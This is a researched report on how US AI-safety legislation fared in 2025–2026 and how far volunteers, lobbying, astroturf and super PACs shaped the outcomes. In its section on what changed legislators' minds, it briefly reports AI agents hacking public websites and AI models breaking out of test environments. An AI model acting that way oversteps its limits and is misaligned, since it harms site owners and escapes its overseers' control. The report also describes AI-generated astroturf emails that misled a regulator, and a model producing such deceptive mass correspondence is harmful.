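Blackburn gave several reasons for opposing the moratorium but didn't mention AI safety volunteers. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said the moratorium could let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She mentioned working with state legislators, parents trying to protect their children online and "the creative community in Tennessee". Tennessee has a large music industry, and the moratorium threatened the state's 2024 law against AI imitations of singers' voices. In a later article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she presented the result as a victory for kids, creators and conservatives.

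Some of these people were her constituents, so her decision is some of the better evidence that constituents can beat well-funded companies. However, they were an organised local industry with jobs and a specific law at stake, not a handful of worried citizens. She also had a personal reason to care about states' powers, since she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee the following month.

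Republican governors pressured senators, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors". Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. Among the unions, the AFL-CIO's transport department wanted workers to be able to seek protection from AI in state legislatures while Congress did nothing, and the Songwriters of North America objected to both the original and the compromise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

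Conservative activists had the most direct route to the White House. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes how Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Davis also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, while the White House's AI adviser, the commerce secretary and Cruz pushed the other way. According to a Verge report that TechYes reposted, Davis and Bannon privately offered Blackburn their support if she abandoned the deal. That offer could have mattered more to a Republican planning a campaign than a large number of emails from strangers.

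#### How many people called?

Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their own states' senators, an average of about 90 per senator. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group that led a coalition of more than 140 organisations, says its campaigns got over 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. PauseAI US credits its own work against preemption with 500 calls, which is about 6 percent of Davis's total, and some of those calls may not have been about this vote.

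All three figures come from the groups that organised the calls, and Demand Progress doesn't say how many of its 100,000 people wrote about the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* cites over 130 organisations, but many of them are presumably among Demand Progress's 140, so adding the two numbers would count those organisations twice.

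Thousands of people called before a public vote on a simple question, with help from governors, a senator defending the music industry and an activist who could phone the president. This partly supports the conclusion of Ben Winters, a consumer advocate quoted in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), that "everyday people can successfully challenge corporate overreach". AI safety volunteers made a small share of the calls and, as far as anyone has shown, did not win any of the four Republican votes.

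### What SB 53 kept and lost

Wiener tried again in California in 2025 with SB 53, a much less demanding bill. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't make developers test their models to a standard the state can enforce. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

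Wiener's AI legislation became weaker twice. The larger change came before he introduced SB 53, when he gave up most of the testing and liability rules in SB 1047. The smaller one came during 2025, when SB 53 lost its requirement for outside audits after the industry lobbied against it.

Lobbying is only one explanation for the first change. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their report closely. A legislator whose bill had just been vetoed would naturally base his next one on the advice of the governor's own experts. The companies still benefited from the veto, because Wiener was working within the limits it set.

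The industry was also less united than it had been in 2024. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the largest developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so the law mostly made those promises mandatory. This made the bill easier to accept and harder to oppose in public. Crediting volunteers with the result is difficult, however, because one of the companies that the law regulates supported their side.

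There is no evidence that visits from volunteers won votes for SB 53 or saved any of its clauses. The volunteers might have helped indirectly by making a transparency law look moderate, as PauseAI US hopes to do. But Newsom's veto and the experts' report are enough to explain the bill's content.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act changed most after the legislature passed it. Its Democratic sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, got it through both chambers in June 2025. According to *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, by the legislation tracker MultiState, their version banned a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself judged that the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. MultiState correctly predicted an enormous lobbying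 campaign aimed at Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass a second bill changing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these "chapter amendments" range from technical corrections to changes that seriously weaken what the legislature approved. They give the governor influence over a bill's wording, in addition to the power to veto it.

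In her first offer, Hochul crossed out the RAISE Act and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53, according to sources who saw the offer and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators rejected the changes. For a while neither side would move, but legislative leaders eventually got some of their demands, according to City & State (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the state Senate's vote on the amendments as 58 to 1, so by then almost nobody was still fighting for the original text.

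The table compares the three versions. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports the penalties and deadlines in Hochul's first offer, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new definition of a large developer.

| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | Hochul's first offer | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
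| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| How the law defines a large developer | By computing | As in California, by revenue | By revenue, above $500 million |

The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which matters because a dangerous incident can spread far in 15 days. They also got Hochul to agree to a new state office to receive the reports, according to her approval memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). They lost the ban and nine tenths of the fines. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying between April and June 2026.

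Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. According to eWEEK, industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed for the weaker terms. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that money and access shaped a law's wording, because the changes match what the industry wanted and came while it was lobbying Hochul, who could make them.

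This still doesn't prove that the industry influenced Hochul's decision. She may have wanted New York and California to have the same rules. Governors often want that, as would many companies with no interest in AI risk. She was also deciding while President Trump was preparing to attack state AI laws, and nearly identical laws in two big states might be easier to defend than different ones. Fundraisers might show only that the industry supports politicians who already agree with it.

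Bores, Gounardes and the legislative leaders won back the stricter deadline. Hochul needed their agreement, which gave them a bargaining position that no volunteer or lobbyist had. Volunteers in New York could have encouraged their own legislators to hold out, but they aren't credited with doing so in any account of the negotiations. They would also have had only about a week to react to a text that the governor hadn't published.

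### After losing in Congress, the moratorium's supporters tried the White House

Five months after the Senate's vote, the president acted alone. Republican leaders had considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill in the autumn of 2025 but gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order directed White House science advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

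An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one hasn't stopped states from passing more. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. The order can still discourage a cautious legislature, especially in a state that relies on the funding.

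Michael Beckel of Issue One told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". Issue One had just found that eight technology companies spent a record $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The timing fits Beckel's explanation, but the administration might have issued the same order even if the companies had spent less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration intent on winning an AI race with China and removing whatever it sees as an obstacle to innovation. If Trump's advisers already held those views, lobbyists didn't need to persuade them, though they could help draft the order.

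Volunteers had almost no way to affect the order. It didn't need a vote, so no legislator had to defend it to constituents, and the president can't run for another term. Volunteers also lacked the advantage that constituents have with their own senator, because all Americans, including the industry's chief executives, are the president's constituents.

The administration then went back to Congress. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the seven priorities the White House sent to legislators on 20 March 2026, which range from protecting children to "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws". Blackburn, who had done much to defeat the moratorium, was by then circulating her own draft. In her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), she agreed with Trump that the country needs "one rulebook for AI", as long as it protects children and creators.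 This was consistent with her position in 2025, when she said Congress should pass such protections before blocking state laws. The 2025 coalition may therefore not hold together against a preemption bill that gives musicians and parents what they want but leaves out frontier safety.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered federal safety rules in return for a freeze on state laws. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance so far of significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Because so many groups opposed it, we can't tell whether the volunteers made any difference.

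### Where the 2026 safety bills stand

Obernolte and Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The table shows the three serious proposals as of 4 December 2026, based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

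| Bill | Who leads it | Main difference from the others | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not passed by either chamber |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before each release | Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Puts government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

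The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what the volunteers want. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, but an emergency power to halt dangerous models would apply sooner.

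Hashim and colleagues call the lack of preemption in all three bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Part of the shift may come from who wrote the bills. Obernolte was the main advocate of preemption in these talks, and he hasn't put his name to the new version of FRONTIER. Democrats lead all three, and the one Republican, Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah's own laws. Republicans who favour preemption could still attach it to a bill that has to pass.

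All three bills will probably have to start again, because this Congress ends on 3 January and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control the next Congress, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Trump in September called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

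The companies have lobbied on these proposals too, but they haven't yet got the text they want. Hashim feared that the weak bill Anthropic circulated in October would prevent stronger regulation later, but by December the main alternatives had become stronger. That is encouraging for the volunteers' side, though SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their strictest provisions when they were close to becoming law.

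Congress took up one AI measure in the autumn, a bill about the effect of data centres on electricity prices, which the House passed on 16 September. It would make state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the bill as relatively toothless and as the only thing Congress could plausibly do on AI before the midterms. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would do nothing else before a six-week recess. Constituents in any district can raise electricity costs with their representative's office and cite the amount they pay.

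### What changed legislators' minds in 2026?

Solender attributes the sudden interest in AI safety to a crisis. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks from their own companies' products, and within a week several bipartisan efforts had begun or resumed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI systems. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites.

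This bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, was the moderate option that PauseCon's volunteers had asked for in April. The volunteers can't have caused it, because the senators had already introduced it in 2025. They might have made a few offices more receptive to it, but the letter gives enough reason for the senators' urgency, and the bill still hasn't had a vote.

The sponsors of the newer bills give similar reasons. Trahan wrote that she joined Obernolte because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer pointed to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs said that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and that Americans were rightly concerned. Of these explanations, only hers mentions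 the public, and she refers to general opinion rather than to anyone who visited her.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, before Axios reported safety alarms inside the leading AI companies, which rules out the popular explanation that the report prompted the bill. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes leading Democrats calling for action on 25 November, after the report. Schiff also introduced the MONITOR Act after the report, on a date confirmed by Targeted News Service, but he had been working on AI proposals since at least September.

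Established organisations moved in the same direction. A joint letter that ARI published in September says the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Its signatories include Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which are not known for concern about human extinction. PauseAI US wants this sort of change, but the letter also cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as its reasons.

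Ordinary callers were active at the same time. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* gave people material for calling Congress about AI and cited warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in support. A separate page on the site supported a bill for an AI "kill switch". These were two of the site's 52 issues, which also included food aid and a triumphal arch. If an incident prompts people to call and legislators to write bills, calls and bills will rise together even if the calls have no effect.

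A legislator's silence about volunteers is only weak evidence that they didn't matter. Politicians use press releases to look decisive, so they are unlikely to say that a constituent persuaded them. Volunteers might also have had an effect that nobody outside the office would know about. For example, an assistant who had met them in April might have understood September's news faster and told the member that it was serious.

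Schiff comes closest to crediting people he has talked to. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he writes that he has spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and that he has been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. He adds that many of those companies and workers are in California. These constituents seem to have persuaded him, but they had an advantage a volunteer from Boise lacks, because some of them build the systems they are warning him about.

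## Can companies imitate or drown out constituents?

Companies can imitate constituents fairly well, mainly by recruiting real ones. Google, Amazon and Facebook have all funded groups that put small-business owners in front of legislators, often without making clear who was paying. Machine-written letters cost even less, and state legislators answered them almost as often as letters written by people. Volunteers can partly get around both problems by meeting staff in person. They have no similar answer to super PACs, because a friendly meeting won't do much to reassure a legislator who fears an $8 million attack on her next campaign, though nobody knows how many legislators have that fear.

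### How to tell a genuine campaign from astroturf

People call a campaign "astroturf", after the artificial grass, when an interest organises and pays for what looks like spontaneous citizen action and hides its role. Campaigners often throw the word at their opponents, so it is fairer to ask the same three questions about everyone:

- Do the people live in the legislator's district or state?
- Do they really hold the view they express?
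- Can the office tell who organised and paid for the contact?

Training, a script or a free plane ticket doesn't make a constituent fake. Suppose a company flies a shop owner to Washington to oppose a bill. If she thinks the bill would hurt her shop and tells the staffer that the company paid for her trip, she is as genuine as any PauseAI US volunteer. The company still has an advantage because it can afford to find and fly in a hundred shop owners while people who disagree stay at home.

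### Small businesses as messengers

In April 2025, Google emailed small-business owners asking them to sign a petition against AB 566, a California bill that would require web browsers to offer an automatic way to refuse the sharing of personal data. According to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025), Google had taken no public position on the bill, and its name wasn't on the petition. The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners. One recipient, Navah Hopkins, lived in Rhode Island and thought the email was misleading.

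The petition probably achieved little. Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the bill, said his office had received no signatures and that he learned about the emails from a reporter. He did delay the bill's start date and add protection from liability for browser companies, but lobbying is a more likely cause of those amendments than the petition. Google had spent nearly $700,000 that year on lobbying state leaders about this and other bills, and had paid almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which openly opposed AB 566. The Markup also credits Google's emails with blocking a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing it, so the emails may not have mattered.

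3C has also exaggerated its support. In 2022 it published a directory of about 5,000 member businesses. Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* reports that when journalists contacted 70 of the businesses, 61 said they weren't members. If those 70 were typical, at most about 640 of the listed businesses were members. 3C took the directory off its website.

Two years earlier, 3C's president, Jake Ward (2020), wrote to a House antitrust subcommittee that was about to question the heads of big technology companies. He warned that small businesses could become "collateral damage" and cited 3C's own finding that 30 percent of them would have shut at least partly during the pandemic without digital tools. Campaign for Accountability's *Big Tech Uses Small Businesses as a PR Shield* names Facebook, Google and Amazon among 3C's backers. The watchdog group found that the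 same few small-business owners, including a plumber in Grandview, Missouri, kept appearing in advertisements supporting the industry's positions.

3C declined to answer The Markup's questions, but its spokesperson said that small-business owners were "deeply concerned" about advertising online and finding customers. Some clearly are. Michelle Mak, who sells baby products in California, told a 3C press conference that she didn't know how she would handle customers who wanted her discounts but not her weekly emails. She lives in the state and seems sincere, so an office that heard from her would only need to know who had organised the event.

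Facebook funded a group of its own, the American Edge Project. It provided all of the group's first $4 million, according to CNBC, and had donated $34 million by the end of 2021, according to Mammoth Times' *Facebook was the main donor to a group that fought antitrust reforms* (2023). American Edge ran a national advertising campaign featuring Clayton Stanley, who led an economic development organisation in northeastern Mississippi. *Facebook-funded American Edge waged a war against regulation* reports that Stanley warned that Washington's plans endangered small businesses, but that no local business had paid for the ads. American Edge also gave grants to organisations in its coalition and commissioned opinion polls, according to Campaign for Accountability.

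American Edge later turned to AI. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* describes a 2024 campaign by the group. Like Build American AI, American Edge doesn't have to name its donors. Meta is more open about some of its election spending, and names one of its political groups, the American Technology Excellence Project, on its website.

### What companies can and can't buy

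The best evidence that constituents influence legislators comes from the Michigan experiment on school bullying, in which a consulting firm recruited the callers. This is bad news for volunteers, because a company could hire the same sort of firm. The callers would be real constituents, and some might sincerely agree with the company.

But a company can't easily create strong feelings. Edward Walker, a UCLA sociologist who studies how companies mobilise their customers, told The Markup that such campaigns work only when people are motivated to speak out, as video game players were when politicians tried to regulate violent games. He warned that campaigns are more likely to backfire when companies contact people indiscriminately. Google's email to Hopkins, for example, turned a customer into a critic who talked to the press.

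AI companies have an unusually easy way to reach potential supporters, because they could ask their chatbots' users to write to Congress. Many users might object to a law that would take away a tool they rely on, but a rule requiring outside audits probably wouldn't worry them much.

### Legislators answered machine-written letters

Writing to a legislator used to take some effort, so a letter was a sign that the writer cared. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner used GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to test whether AI had changed this. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

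Students first wrote 12 letters, one left-wing and one right-wing on each of six issues: guns, abortion and reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write 100 new ones for each position. A program then emailed about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's. It sent 32,398 emails, or between four and five per legislator.

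*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators replied to 17.3 percent of emails written by students and 15.4 percent of those written by a machine. At those rates, getting 100 replies would take about 580 student emails or 650 machine-written ones, and the extra 70 would cost almost nothing. The two reply rates were nearly the same on guns and health care. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate for machine-written emails was about four percentage points lower.

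The experiment compared letters written by a machine with letters written by students, and none came from real constituents, so the results don't show that the machine's letters were as good as a constituent's. An email from someone who mentions her street and her children's school might have done much better than both. A reply also doesn't show that a letter had influence, because an office can send one without the legislator ever hearing about the issue.

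GPT-3 also wrote poorly by today's standards. One of its letters introduced "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Models in 2026 rarely make such mistakes, so the two-point gap has probably shrunk. Some legislators said they could still spot a fake because they represented so few people that they would recognise the name, but a US senator represents too many people to do that.

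Easily generated text doesn't necessarily favour the richer side. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others. An organised campaign against the rules generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported them generated 7 million with a simple program. Officials noticed because only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique. With a modern chatbot, the student could have made each of his comments different.

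An AI safety volunteer could also flood Congress with messages for a few dollars. She would gain little, and she has more to lose than a company does if offices stop trusting their mail, because companies have lobbyists whom staff already know, while most people who contact Congress do it in writing.

### The 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7 to 5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Items on its agenda normally get a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the agency asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written. Of the five who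 answered, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Three out of five is alarming, but with so few answers, the true share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Some of the three may have clicked a button and forgotten. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4 percent, which is believable for a real campaign, though nobody outside the company knows what the AI did.

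Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, said it informed people about an expensive rule and made it easy for them to contact the board. He didn't say who had paid for it. In March 2026, legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had supported the fees, so it had its own reasons to want the emails discredited.

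People at the agency believed the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The reprint's headline states this as fact, but the board had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But one changed vote would have made a tie, so even a small effect could have mattered.

The case is a warning for AI bills because the usual defence, checking addresses, would have failed. The three supposed senders who denied writing were real local people, and the agency discovered the problem only by asking them. A legislative office could also phone ten of the people behind any sudden wave of emails, which would take an intern an afternoon.

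### Is meeting in person worth more now?

Meeting in person is probably worth more now because letters have become less informative. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of AI agents' requests that badly strains a public service.

Something like this has reached the British parliament. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) describes 18 months in an MP's office, where answering campaign emails took hours even though each had taken its sender less than a minute. The office told constituents to expect slower answers to mass campaigns. In this year's survey of MPs' staff, respondents estimated that email had doubled in a year, and 64 percent were struggling with the demands of the job. A staffer at another office thinks about half the emails involve AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence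 Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload*. The email figures are staff estimates, and nobody has a reliable way to count.

Congress was short of time even before AI. Neblo (2025) told a House hearing that probably only about one adult in seven contacts a member of Congress in a year, and that these messages still regularly overwhelm staff. Wilson has since warned congressional offices that lobbyists and advocacy groups are already using AI agents to contact them.

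Congressional offices have responded by using AI too. Staffers use chatbots to sort constituents' mail, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House rules let staffers draft replies with a chatbot if they don't tell it who the constituent is, but most staffers who spoke to the newspaper didn't know the rules. Chatbots may now write letters to Congress and also answer them, with hardly any attention from the constituent or the office.

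A volunteer who meets a staffer in person avoids these problems. Kriner expects legislators to rely more on local polls and public meetings as they lose trust in their mail. Few people turn up in person, which helps those who do. In a survey by an Ohio State University institute (IDEA, 2025), half of the 219 people who had contacted a member of Congress had sent an email, and only 16 percent had gone to a town hall meeting.

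However, a staffer who spends the morning clearing emails has less time for meetings in the afternoon. Visiting in person protects volunteers only against fake constituents, and a company can fly real ones in. It can also commission local polls.

### Do the volunteers pass the same test?

Safety organisations also recruit people, train them and tell them what to say. Most of their volunteers' meetings pass the three-question test, but some of the organisations' other tactics don't.

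| Contact | Real constituents? | Do they hold the view? | Is the sponsor clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's petition against AB 566 | Some lived in other states | Some did, but Hopkins objected | No, the petition was in 3C's name |
| American Edge's ads with Stanley | Yes, in Mississippi | Apparently | No, Facebook's role was easy to miss |
| CiviClick's emails | Apparently | Two of five confirmed it, three denied writing | No |
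| Most PauseCon meetings | Yes | Almost certainly, given the trip | Yes, PauseAI US booked them |
| Calls in 2025 to other states' senators | No | Probably | No, a script called them "concerned citizens" |

The calls in the last row came from the Effective Altruism Forum post about the moratorium on state AI laws. Telling a senator's office you are a concerned citizen isn't a lie, but it can lead the office to assume you live in the state. No constituent attended the PauseCon meeting at Representative Escobar's office either, which was harmless if the two visitors explained who they were.

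Scripts pose more of a risk on the second question. A volunteer with no children should replace the frightened parent's story in PauseAI's sample script with one of her own. Even a true story is less persuasive once a staffer has heard four visitors tell it in the same order.

The volunteers' clearest advantage is on the third question, but they could lose it. If Public First Action started quietly paying for constituents' flights to Washington, it would be copying 3C. A staffer who later learned that some of the money came from Anthropic might feel misled, even if every visitor had been sincere.

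### The attack on Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, aimed nearly all its negative advertising at Bores, the co-author of New York's frontier AI law. PaidForPolitics lists $8.2 million of spending against candidates by the groups that want lighter regulation, and after rounding, all of it went against Bores. The same groups spent $27.9 million helping 50 other candidates, an average of about $560,000 each. They backed both parties, including $2.3 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race and $1.4 million for Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr. in an Illinois House race.

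Bores warned that the attack would deter other legislators from regulating AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes how he became known nationally as an underdog fighting technology money. His warning was plausible, but this image also made it useful to his campaign. Leading the Future says it supports regulating AI but wants Congress to take the lead.

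His defeat in June doesn't prove that the attack worked. The primary was very competitive, Public First outspent the industry's network, and he had to defend his past job at Palantir, a data company that worked on immigration enforcement. He might have lost without any AI money on either side.

The general election results are no easier to interpret. In races with a declared winner, 69 percent of the industry side's $6.8 million backed the winner, compared with 77 percent of the safety side's $1.1 million. A super PAC could get close to 100 percent by supporting only candidates in safe seats, without changing any results. It might still benefit, since a new member might remember who helped her.

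### Why election results can't measure fear

Deterrence works even on legislators whom nobody attacks. Suppose 200 legislators around the country were each considering an AI safety bill, and 20 of them dropped the idea after seeing what happened to Bores. The industry would have stopped 20 bills for $8.2 million, or $410,000 each, even if Bores had won. None of the 20 would have cast a vote or issued a press release about dropping the idea.

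The race could also have had the opposite effect and encouraged ambitious state legislators to take up AI safety. Until 2026, a state legislator who wrote an AI bill could expect little national attention and no outside money. Bores got plenty of attention and about $15 million in outside money.

The actions of members of Congress after the primary fit either account. Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, so the attack didn't frighten everyone. But the outline of the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, both stricter than Trahan's bill, appeared only after the November election. Their sponsors may have waited until a super PAC could no longer punish them that year. However, September's warnings from inside the AI companies explain the timing at least as well, and Senator Schiff doesn't face voters again until 2030.

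A researcher could look for deterrence by checking whether, after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, legislators who faced a serious primary challenge in 2026 sponsored fewer AI bills than those who didn't face one. State legislators planning to run for Congress would be especially interesting because they had the most to fear from a national super PAC. The comparison would miss bills that their sponsors quietly weakened.

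For now, a volunteer can't tell a nervous legislator how likely an attack is, but can offer a vote and perhaps a few weekends of knocking on doors. That might matter in a state legislative race decided by a few hundred votes. In a race like Bores's, only other rich donors gave help on the same scale as the attack. Volunteers who want someone to sponsor a strict bill would do better to start with legislators who have safe seats or several years left in their terms.
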